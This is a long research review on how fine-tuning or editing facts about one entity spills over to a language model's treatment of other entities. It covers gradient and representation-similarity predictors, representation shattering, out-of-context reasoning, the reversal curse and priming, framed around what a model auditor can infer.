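CLaRE's correlations were 62.2% higher on average than GradSim's. CLaRE also needs less computation, because it runs the model forwards and stops partway, while GradSim has to work backwards through the model to find the gradient for every parameter. Across seven models, CLaRE was 2.74 times as fast and cut peak memory use by a factor of 2.85. It also needs less storage. For Llama 3 8B, a fact takes up about 16 kilobytes with CLaRE and 32 gigabytes as a full gradient, so the whole collection would need under 200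 megabytes with CLaRE and more than 360 terabytes as full gradients. Newer techniques can compress gradients, but they still require the backward computation.

The accuracy figures may make CLaRE look better than it is. Baser and colleagues picked pairs to cover a wide range of observed changes, which tends to raise correlations. They also scored only the size of each change. A strongly negative GradSim should predict a large change in the opposite direction, but a ranking that keeps the minus sign puts that pair at the bottom. For Llama 3, their layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 between CLaRE and the change in the whole output, still well above GradSim's.

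A bigger reservation is that all five editing methods belong to ROME's family and rewrite weights in or near the layers where CLaRE measures similarity. With ROME, an edit's effect on another subject depends on how much the two subjects' keys overlap, so a measure of internal similarity at that depth has an obvious advantage. The results therefore don't show that CLaRE would beat gradients at predicting the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, in which gradients drive the changes.

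Facts with CLaRE scores below about 0.7 hardly changed, and the effects rose sharply above that level. But a high score does not guarantee a large effect. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden score 0.88, but moving Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues describe the effects for other close pairs as minimal too, though some look larger than that. Changing Germany's official language in Llama 3 shifted the log-probability of "Polish" for Poland by 1.43. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the probability of "Polish" changed by a factor of about four.

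The closest neighbours also vary between models. In GPT-J, the facts with the most neighbours above 0.7 are about film and music stars, and Kate Winslet's citizenship has 1,257 such neighbours. In Llama 3, the facts with the most are mostly about countries, and the top one has 89.

### Measuring the damage from fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues choose which facts to check after an edit by how closely each fact's representation resembles that of the edited fact. Their measure, Graphical Impact Evaluation, is the average change in perplexity across the most similar facts. They report that it captures 90% of the overall effect with a tenth of the computation needed to follow links in a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts.

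Their results for plain fine-tuning are less consistent. After a single edit, perplexity rose by 5.8 for facts one link away in the graph and by 10.5 for facts with no link at all, so the more distant facts were damaged more. Similarity was a better predictor, with a rise of 11.0 for the closest facts and 8.9 for unconnected ones. After 50 edits, both patterns reversed. *RippleBench* (2025) allows a more systematic check because it automatically generates questions at increasing distances in meaning from a chosen concept.

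The clearest evidence on fine-tuning comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which deliberately varied the overlap. The experiment fine-tuned a model on 10,000 false facts that assigned invented places to countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee, and two more sets of names were in between. Forgetting of facts outside the training data was 2.1 percentage points with the codes, 3.8 and 7.2 with the intermediate names, and 10.3 with the realistic ones. It increased with each set's overlap with real places in the base model. Because the amount of training was the same and only the names differed, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation across existing facts.

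The 2.1 points that remained with random codes look more like general drift. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a minimal mathematical model that allows both effects. Each fact's key combines a direction common to all facts with a random direction of its own, and fine-tuning on new facts moves the old ones partly together and partly separately. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3 8B, that is 1/64, so a single new fact has little effect on an unrelated one except through the common direction. In the toy model, the common direction would be like an extra number shared by A, B and C, so that training on A also raised C.

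### What overlap can tell an auditor

An auditor needs the finished model's parameters to compute these scores, not just the ability to send prompts, but doesn't need its training data. If the model seems to favour A, the auditor can use the scores to choose which entities to test next and, perhaps more usefully, which to use as controls, because pairs with low CLaRE scores almost never affected each other. If the model also favours B but A and B have little overlap, spillover from A is a less likely explanation. It remains possible, since holding a third entity in place can move one that has no overlap with A, as happened to C.

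The scores cannot show which entity the developer fine-tuned the model on, or whether it was either of them. The inner product of g_A and g_B is the same in either order, so to a first approximation, a step on A's statement changes B's log-probability by as much as a step of the same size on B's statement would change A's. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states this symmetry as a theorem. Two shoe companies may also have similar gradients in a model that nobody has fine-tuned on either.

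An auditor who also had the base model could learn more by measuring actual changes across several entities. In the toy model, one step on A gives scores of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, while one step on B gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. C moves only when the training is about B. The trained entity moves most in both cases because all the vectors have the same length. In a real model, an untrained entity with a longer gradient could move more than the trained one.

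Overlap doesn't distinguish spillover from changes that the training implies. GradSim worked best for facts that *should* have changed. CLaRE scores also don't measure direction, so they don't show whether training on A would make the model warmer or colder toward B.

The experiments also tested all of these predictors on facts, and none trained a model to favour anyone. A disposition usually comes from thousands of conversations, each with its own gradient, and an auditor without the training data would have to guess what those conversations contained. The auditor also has to measure after fine-tuning, whereas Baser and colleagues measured before the edits. If the training changed how the model represents A and B, their overlap in the finished model may differ from the overlap that shaped how the update spread.

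## How models arrange related entities internally, and what retraining does to the arrangement

The internal vectors that CLaRE compares are learned from text rather than designed. Whether an update about company A is likely to affect how the model treats company B therefore depends partly on which vectors training tends to place close together.

### Reading an entity out of a model

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, and each layer of the model then adds to that vector. To see how the model represents an entity, a researcher runs it on the entity's name and records the vector at the last piece of the name after a chosen layer. By then the model has usually combined the pieces, so the vector at "Tower" can encode the Eiffel Tower instead of towers in general. In Llama 2 7B, the vector is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers.

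A *linear probe* is a formula that tests what information such vectors contain. It multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To build one for latitude, researchers leave the model unchanged and use thousands of places to find the weights that bring the totals closest to the true latitudes, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. They then test the probe on places they did not use to find the weights. If it predicts their latitudes accurately, a weighted sum is enough to recover latitude from the model's activity.

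In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) built probes of this kind for six collections of names. The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probes' predictions account for.

| Collection | Names | What the probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.91 |
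| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did little better.

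Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could score well even if the model contained nothing like a map. The model might encode only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn from its training examples where each country is. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training probes. Their error measure, for which guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for the places left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position.

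*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes a stronger case for the country explanation. Barenholtz repeated two of the tests with *static* vectors, which come from counting or predicting which words appear near each other and involve no language model. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, one per place, reached 0.79, while Llama 2 7B reached about 0.9 on the same places. For year of death, the article vectors almost matched Llama 2, at 0.80 to 0.82.

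Predicting the average position of a place's country gives an R² of 0.96. When Barenholtz removed from Llama 2's vectors everything that a country label could predict, R² fell to 0.01 or less, although what remained still held some information about where places lie within a country. With whole continents left out, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average.

For entity spillover, it matters little whether this arrangement is really a map. Two towns have similar vectors largely because they are in the same country, and texts about them share a language, institutions and neighbouring places. Texts about two shoe companies also share vocabulary.

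### What makes two entities near

An entity can be near A in one sense but not in others. B is in the same category as A, since both make running shoes. A football club from A's home town is in the same region. A newspaper whose owner funds the same party as A's founder is in the same political camp. Journalists may mention A most often with a sprinter it sponsors, who shares none of these with A. A test that looks for spillover only among shoe companies would miss any spillover to the sprinter.

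On average, words from closely related categories are mentioned together more often, at least when they are ordinary nouns. Nava and Wyart (2026) showed this in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* using WordNet, a database that links general words such as "animal" to more specific ones such as "bird" and "owl". Words with fewer links between them appear together more often, after allowing for how common each word is. In a small tree of organisms, the fitted association falls by about 70% with every extra link. Nava and Wyart prove that this pattern alone would make static vectors separate broad branches first (animals from plants) and finer ones later (birds from fish). They found the same order in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, uses to choose its next word. Individual pairs vary, however, and a company and its sponsored athlete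 could easily be an exception.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact account of how a model could represent category membership. In their theory, the vector for "animal" has the same inner product with every animal word's output vector, and zero with every other word's. If "dog" had a larger product than "robin", pushing the model toward animals in general would also favour dogs over robins. For the same reason, the "animal" vector must be at right angles to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3, and report that these vectors fit the theory.

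The theory suggests how an update to one entity could spread to others that share its categories. Suppose A's vector is the sum of three parts, for "company", "shoemaker" and what is unique to A, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. B shares the first two parts, and C, the maker of garden furniture, shares only the first. The cosine is then 2/3 between A and B and 1/3 between A and C. In the linear toy model used earlier, training that raises A's score by 1 would raise B's by 2/3 and C's by 1/3. Treating C's rise as general drift and subtracting it from the other two gives a spillover ratio of (2/3 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 0.5.

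How much of this geometry comes from training is disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, shows that the right angles also appear when random numbers replace the model's output vectors. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and in a space that large, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. The evidence that related words share parts of their vectors does not depend on the right angles, and this sharing is what matters for spillover.

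Park and colleagues' method also works only for concepts that are a single piece in the model's vocabulary, which excludes most names. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points this out, using the example of Babe Ruth belonging to the category "baseball player", and extends the study to named entities in the middle layers. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model can write out an entity's full name when given only the entity's internal vector and a trained prompt. This is good evidence that one vector can represent a whole person or place.

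Some entities may even share a single neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) matches named places to individual neurons in a model's early layers. Australia, India and Canada each have their own, but Japan and the Empire of Japan share one. Fine-tuning that changed what this neuron contributes would presumably affect the model's answers about both, even if the training examples were all about the empire in the 1930s.

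Whether a model places liberal or conservative words nearer to "good" seems to depend heavily on the prompt. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) recorded vectors for 9,493 common words in Llama 3.1 8B. They built axes such as good–bad by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. With no special instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (a correlation of 0.02). When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer the liberal end tended to be nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.75. When it told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, words nearer the conservative end tended to be nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.79.

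If the same is true of politicians' names, an auditor who measures overlap from the names alone could miss a connection that appears in political conversations. The geometry depends on both the model and the prompt, so it makes sense to measure it in the kind of prompt where the auditor will look for spillover.

### One edit in a ring of 2,048 entities

These studies describe arrangements in models that are not being edited or retrained. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) examines how editing a fact affects an arrangement. The researchers built an artificial world so that they would know every fact in it and how the facts are related.

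The world has 2,048 entities, known only by number. Nishi and colleagues placed all of them around a ring three times, in a new random order each time, so an entity's neighbours in one ring are usually far from it in the others. Each ring has eight relations, which point to the entities one to four places away in either direction. Each training text is a random walk, written as an entity, a relation, the entity that relation leads to, and so on.

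A small two-layer model trained on 100 million of these sequences correctly recalled 98.3%, 93.7% and 99.4% of the facts tested in the three rings. It was almost as accurate on facts that were missing from training but follow from others. For example, if 7 comes directly after 3 clockwise, then 3 comes directly after 7 anticlockwise. When Nishi and colleagues reduced the model's vectors to a few dimensions for plotting, the entities formed a ring in the right order. The ring appeared at the word for the relation but not at the entity's own number, because only the relation word identifies which ring the question is about.

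They then used ROME to change a single fact, such as which entity comes next after number 1,154. The *distance* of an edit is the number of places between the old answer and the new one. To measure the damage to the arrangement, they computed the distances between the vectors of every pair of entities before and after the edit, and compared the two tables:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ ÷ ‖D_before‖

Here D is the table of distances, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is zero if no distance changes. If two entities swap places on an otherwise perfect ring, R is above zero, because each has moved relative to the others.

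The next table shows averages over edits that replaced a correct fact with a false one. The "unrelated ring" is one that the edit did not concern and that nothing in the editing method was meant to protect. PMET, a later editing method, is the mildest of the four that Nishi and colleagues tested.

| Distance of edit | ROME: recall, edited ring | ROME: recall, unrelated ring | ROME: R, unrelated ring | PMET: recall, unrelated ring | PMET: R, unrelated ring |
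|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 points | −1.8 points | 1.84 | −1.0 points | 1.83 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −67.0 | 21.89 | −43.4 | 6.14 |
| 3 | −77.1 | −76.1 | 26.52 | −44.3 | 5.75 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −77.9 | 28.68 | −52.7 | 6.31 |

One false fact could thus erase most of what the model had learned. Nishi and colleagues call this *representation shattering*, and the ring collapses in the plots. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Corrections that distorted the ring more also lowered accuracy more, and R accounted for about 90% of the variation in that loss.

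They conclude that shattering grows with the distance between the old fact and the new one, but most of the growth occurs between one place and two. Beyond two places, R rises more slowly with ROME and roughly levels off with PMET and the other two later methods.

The columns for the unrelated ring make these results hard to attribute to entity spillover. Editing the order of one ring changes no facts about the other two, yet recall fell almost exactly as much in them. If facts about the edited ring count as near and facts about an unrelated ring as controls, the net change is close to zero and nearly all the damage is general drift. Averages over a whole ring could still hide some spillover, because recall may have fallen more for entities next to the edited one than for those on the far side. R covers the whole arrangement and does not separate the two groups.

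The model's small size probably contributes to such widespread damage. Its vectors have only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so two random directions typically overlap by about 1/5, compared with 1/64 in Llama 3 8B. Updating one entity in the small model therefore has a good chance of moving all the others.

### Months and cities

Nishi and colleagues also looked for shattering in pretrained models, starting with the months, which form a ring in Llama 3 8B's activity. They inserted 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. For eight months after January, the correct answer is September, and the false answers were August, July and June, which are one, two and three months away from the correct one. As this distance increased, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, gradually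 fell. Greater distances also distorted the arrangement of the months more in Mamba 2.8B, which has a different internal design.

The other check, on GPT-2 XL, used entities closer to those that concern an auditor, namely 25 large cities in France, Spain, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom. A single edit moving Paris to Spain drew the vectors for all the cities and countries closer together. Moving Paris to the United Kingdom, which was farther from France in the model's arrangement, distorted the vectors more. Nishi and colleagues repeated this for every city, moving it once to the country nearest its own in the arrangement and once to the farthest. The farther move caused about 15% more distortion on average, a much smaller difference than in the artificial world, and they describe the result as preliminary.

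The edits to Paris changed how GPT-2 XL encodes Milan and Berlin. But Nishi and colleagues included no comparison group, such as composers or chemical elements, so the change could be specific to European places or affect everything the model encodes. They also give no figures showing whether the model's answers about the other cities got worse.

### From closeness to cause

A probe that finds A and B close together has found a correlation in the model's activity, but the model may not use the information the probe recovers, as Gurnee and Tegmark note. They partly tested whether it does by holding one neuron in Llama 2 7B, whose activity tracks release dates, at a series of fixed values. This changed the decade the model gave for a famous song, film and book. The neuron evidently affects answers about dates, but the experiment does not show that training the model on one song would change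 its answers about another from the same year.

Nishi and colleagues argue that varying an edit's distance comes close to intervening on the geometry. They call the evidence for a causal link compelling, though short of formal proof. But a more distant edit is probably also a bigger one. ROME shifts every other entity in proportion to the change in the edited one, so if a distant answer's value is farther from the old value, every entity moves more, regardless of how the entities are arranged. Comparing edits of equal size that distort the ring by different amounts would help separate the two explanations.

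Steering experiments, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's activity while it runs without changing its parameters, provide more direct evidence. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, did this with 360 words and 32 axes such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. For example, they might push the model's vector for "piano" toward "beautiful" and then test whether the model associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". The size and direction of the change on the second axis closely followed the cosine between the two axes. The effects on other axes were much weaker in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but so was the effect on the steered axis.

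Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee repeated the steering under their liberal and conservative instructions, which change the angles between axes without changing any parameters. Where the liberal instruction brought two axes closer together than the conservative one did, steering along one had a larger effect on the other. Across 1,056 combinations, differences in angle predicted differences in effect with a correlation of 0.69. A political instruction also changes other things about the model's answers, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the angles, but it is better evidence than one fixed arrangement could provide.

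In both experiments, the effect spreads from one attribute of a word to another attribute of the same word. Entity spillover, by contrast, spreads between entities and follows training, which changes the model's parameters. The steering results make it plausible, but don't show, that closeness matters for attitudes toward companies or politicians.

A suitable experiment would set how close A and B are before training any attitude. A researcher could invent both companies and fine-tune two copies of a model on made-up news, identical except that B makes running shoes in one copy and garden furniture in the other. After confirming that B's vector is closer to A's in the first copy, the researcher would train both copies to praise A and compare the net change for B. Because B is close to A in one copy and serves as the control in the other, neither its name nor its reputation could explain a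 difference. The experiment with invented place names, such as Bergadena, varied overlap in a similar way, but for facts rather than attitudes.

That would not show whether the spillover came from the closeness itself or from some other effect of reading that B makes shoes. In a second experiment, researchers could find the part of the vector that A and B share and prevent fine-tuning from moving the model's activity along it. If the shared part causes the spillover, B should gain less praise while A keeps most of its own. Blocking a random direction of the same size should have little effect on either.

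## Inferences from training documents about invented chatbots and unnamed cities

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on news reports that A, the running-shoe company, poured dye into a river. The reports don't mention Mara Lind, but the model learned in pretraining that she is A's chief executive. If its answers about her then become colder, the model may have combined the fact that she runs A with the fact that A polluted a river. Overlapping vectors may have little to do with the change.

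Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, which means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training that are not in the prompt. It allows training about one entity to change how the model treats another if the model knows how the two are related, as with a company and its chief executive, even if they have little in common. When an effect spreads because two entities are similar, for example from A to its rival B, the model doesn't need to know of a relation between them.

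### Seven invented chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that had only read about a behaviour would show it. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. For example, Pangolin replies in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of these chatbots, with no examples of their replies, and then asked it to answer ordinary questions as each one. The prompt for Pangolin did not mention German, so the model had to recall the description and act on it.

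When the training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the model behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues attribute that difference to noise in the scoring. Replacing the repeated sentence with 300 different wordings raised the rate to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots at work, without the rewording, did not help. Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions, although even the smallest could learn to recite them.

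A harder test identified the chatbot only by the company that made it. Some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin replies in German, but no document stated both. The prompt then asked for a reply from Latent's assistant. LLaMA 13B had the highest average score across the seven chatbots, at 9%. A model that always answered correctly for one chatbot and never for the others would average only 14%, so a low average doesn't rule out success on a particular chatbot. With one version of the prompt, GPT-3 replied in German to most questions, which is hard to explain unless it had combined the two facts.

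Berglund and colleagues also trained LLaMA 7B with rewards. The prompt asked in English for a film review, and the reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. A copy first trained on documents about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. A copy trained without those documents never learned to get the larger reward. Afterwards, the first copy also tended to reply in German when the prompt named other chatbots. This could be spillover between chatbots or a general tendency to write in German.

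### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a test in which the model had to work out the identities of unnamed cities. The researchers gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city giving its distance or direction from other places. Those places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed the city. They also added noise to the distances so the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. They trained ten copies of the model, each with different code names.

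The fine-tuned models gave the right answer 56% of the time when asked which city a code name stood for. They assigned the right answer an average probability of 57% in multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did better. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training statements in GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it write out any reasoning, it essentially failed. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the locations during training, not while answering. The paper still calls the ability unreliable because results varied with the task and the wording.

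In this experiment, the model applies its knowledge of a familiar entity to a new one, attributing the food of Paris to City 50337. For entity spillover, training on City 50337 would have to change how the model treats Paris. The experiment did not test this, for example by adding complaints about restaurants in City 50337 to the training data and checking whether the model then rated restaurants in Paris lower. A model that can infer Paris from the code name may not be able to make the connection in reverse.

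### Links that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". One set of 30 facts always put the description first, and another always put the name first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

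| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

After the model was trained on facts that put the name before the description, prompting it with the description made it no more likely to give the right name than a random one. But language models can reverse such a fact when it appears in the prompt, so they can make the inference.

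*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse in terms of inverse relations, for which "B is A" is shorthand. The inverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". Swapping only the names would give "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise", which is false.

Real families showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could name a popular celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second test used only the pairs GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction. GPT-4's training may also have taught it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But LLaMA models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

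Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that a training step on "A is B" may change how the model represents A so that A leads to B, but that nothing in the step requires B to lead to A. ROME's edits are also one-way because they are tied to the subject's key.

Later work found ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their usual order. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that train a model to fill in hidden words. The models could answer reversed questions only if training had made them predict the source entity, and they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

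The direction of the link therefore matters in the river example. To use news about A when answering a question about Lind, the model must first get from her name to A. If it has mostly read "A's chief executive, Mara Lind", it may be able to name her when asked about A but not name A when asked about her. News about Lind could then affect answers about A, while news about A left answers about her unchanged. Gradient overlap has no built-in direction, so a lopsided effect would be some evidence that the change spread along a relation. Unequal gradient lengths can also produce a lopsided effect, however.

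### Combining a new fact with an old one

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested newer models on questions that require two facts. For example, if the training data change a person's citizenship to Japanese, the model must name the head of state of that person's country without writing out its reasoning. After fine-tuning, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could recall the new fact 97–100% of the time, and they already knew 86–91% of the second facts. The first row below gives their accuracy on the same questions before fine-tuning. The last two rows cover facts that each model had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

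| Percentage correct | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Two-step questions through the new fact | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Same kind of fact about other subjects | 42 | 26 | 33 |
| Unrelated facts | 83 | 65 | 75 |

Many of the wrong answers simply repeated the new fact, giving "Japan" as the head of state.

Shi traces the failure to the middle layers, where the model starts to use the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" to look up the second fact. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5's vector for this phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, even late in the lookup. When Shi replaced this vector with the model's own vector for the new country, accuracy on one form of the questions rose from at most 28% to about 55%. Fine-tuning had changed which word the model outputs without changing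 the vector that the next step depends on. A training method that also adjusts this vector reached 62–71% accuracy across the three models.

The river example puts the facts in a different order, with the known link first (Lind runs A) and the new fact second (A polluted a river). After ordinary fine-tuning, models correctly answered 81–89% of questions with that structure. These scores may not show that the new fact spread along the relation, because the correct answer is the word that training made more likely. A model that had started to output "Japan" too readily would score well without using the link.

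The third row of the table suggests that something like this happened, since more than half of the models' previously correct answers about other subjects became wrong. Models edited with AlphaEdit, the method that limits damage to other facts, kept 93–99% of the facts checked but correctly answered only 2–12% of questions that referred to the edited subject through another entity. This is not conclusive either, because the edit depends on the subject's name, which those questions leave out.

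The gap does not seem to close quickly as models get larger. Qwen2.5 14B answered 38% of the two-step questions using the new fact and 61% using its original facts. This 23-point gap is almost the same as the 7B model's. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a model often fails to use the linking entity in its later layers even after identifying it correctly. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on artificial facts and found that a standard design answered almost no two-step questions if the linking entity had never appeared in a two-step training example.

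Richer training documents produce much wider effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each, they trained the model on 40,000 varied invented documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Sheshadri and colleagues also used varied invented documents for one version of their models. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model applied this temperature in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The belief also affected its answers to questions that did not mention baking temperatures, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Editing the model with AlphaEdit had much weaker effects, and training on paraphrases of one text generalised less well than training on varied documents.

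The model may have read some of these consequences directly rather than inferring them, because the documents described a world in which the false fact was true, including some of its implications. Another language model judged the answers, and Slocum and colleagues left out the ambiguous ones. They acknowledge that they tested isolated facts, not values or attitudes.

Models in current use can draw inferences several steps removed from an implanted fact, at least when trained on tens of thousands of varied documents. Smaller open models do this much less reliably when they are trained on a few sentences and answer without written reasoning. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, many of which write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model could first recall which company Lind runs and then recall the news about it, which should make beliefs spread between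 related entities more often than Shi's figures suggest.

### One odd sentence about vermilion

A single short text can lead a model to apply what it learned to similar things, without needing to combine facts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, used another language model to write 1,320 texts, each leading up to one of 12 key words for colours, places, jobs and foods. In one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this text, a model wrote that polluted water can be vermilion and also used the word for sand and human skin.

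Sun and colleagues trained on one text at a time, including it in 20 to 40 consecutive training steps alongside seven ordinary examples. They then measured *priming*, which is how many times more probable the key word had become, on average, after other prompts on the same theme. When the key word was a colour, one such prompt was "The color of the sand typically is". The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs. Priming therefore depended on how closely a prompt resembled the training text and did not require a logical connection between them.

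The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the key word in the text before training. Texts tended to cause priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. Length, readability and the model's overall difficulty in predicting the text were less reliable predictors. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held separately for each of the 12 key words, so it doesn't simply reflect some words being rarer than others. Three presentations of a text, 20 steps apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

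Priming is a ratio, so a large score doesn't always mean a visible change. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the word is 100 times as probable, but the model will still almost never write it.

One remedy is to rewrite the text with "stepping stones", intermediate ideas that lead up to the surprising word and make it less improbable. Sun and colleagues did this for the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, and the models still learned the original text. Some of the fall may be due to chance, since extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated. But stepping stones also reduced priming more than ordinary paraphrasing or adding the text's logical consequences did.

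The other remedy discards the largest 8% of the parameter changes. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96%. The model still remembered the text almost as well and predicted Wikipedia articles no worse. The remedy also reduced priming in Gemma and Llama. Sun and colleagues found it by accident and cannot explain why it works. They cannot fully explain priming either. In PaLM 2, priming grew along with memorisation during the first few training steps, but in Gemma and Llama it did not.

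If the key word were A's name, a surprising text about A could make the model mention A whenever someone asked about running shoes. B would then appear in fewer recommendations, even if the model's answers to direct questions about B stayed the same.

### Telling relation from likeness

If the effect of the reports about the river spreads only along relations, the model's answers about Lind should change, but its answers about B and about the chief executive of C, the garden furniture maker, should not. If the effect spreads only by likeness, answers about B should change even though the reports aren't about B, and answers about Lind should change only to the extent that her vector overlaps with A's. Both kinds of spread can happen in the same model, so an observer needs to test all of these entities.

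Shi's table includes something close to a test of likeness. If the unrelated facts are treated as controls, scores on facts of the same kind about other subjects fell by 39 to 42 percentage points more than scores on the controls. That is a large effect for training on a single fact, although each edit involved 40 passes through the training sentences, which may have made the damage worse. The questions were of the same type, such as the colour of sand and the colour of joy, but the other subjects did not necessarily resemble the edited one. Separating the effect of similar subjects from that of similar questions would require asking the same question about people who resemble the edited person and people who do not.

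A link between two entities doesn't show that a change came from inference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned four recent open models on false facts and tested them on other facts, up to five links away in a knowledge graph, that should have stayed the same. In one set of runs with Qwen3.5 9B, 94% of previously correct answers became wrong for facts one link away, as did 75% for facts five links away. If the most distant facts serve as controls, only about 19 percentage points of the damage are specific to the closest ones.

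Similarity in the spelling of the two entities' names barely predicted which answers would change, with a correlation of 0.05, but this doesn't rule out similarity between their internal vectors. In all four models, answers were more likely to become wrong when the correct answer was a popular entity, meaning one that many other facts point to. Answers about a chief executive could therefore change simply because she is famous or closely connected to other entities. A change supports inference only if it follows from the new fact. For instance, the model might mention the river when discussing Lind's record, rather than just get her birthplace wrong.

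A change that spreads to a related entity is not always entity spillover. The reports could reasonably lower the model's opinion of Lind's management, but a lower opinion of her children would be spillover.

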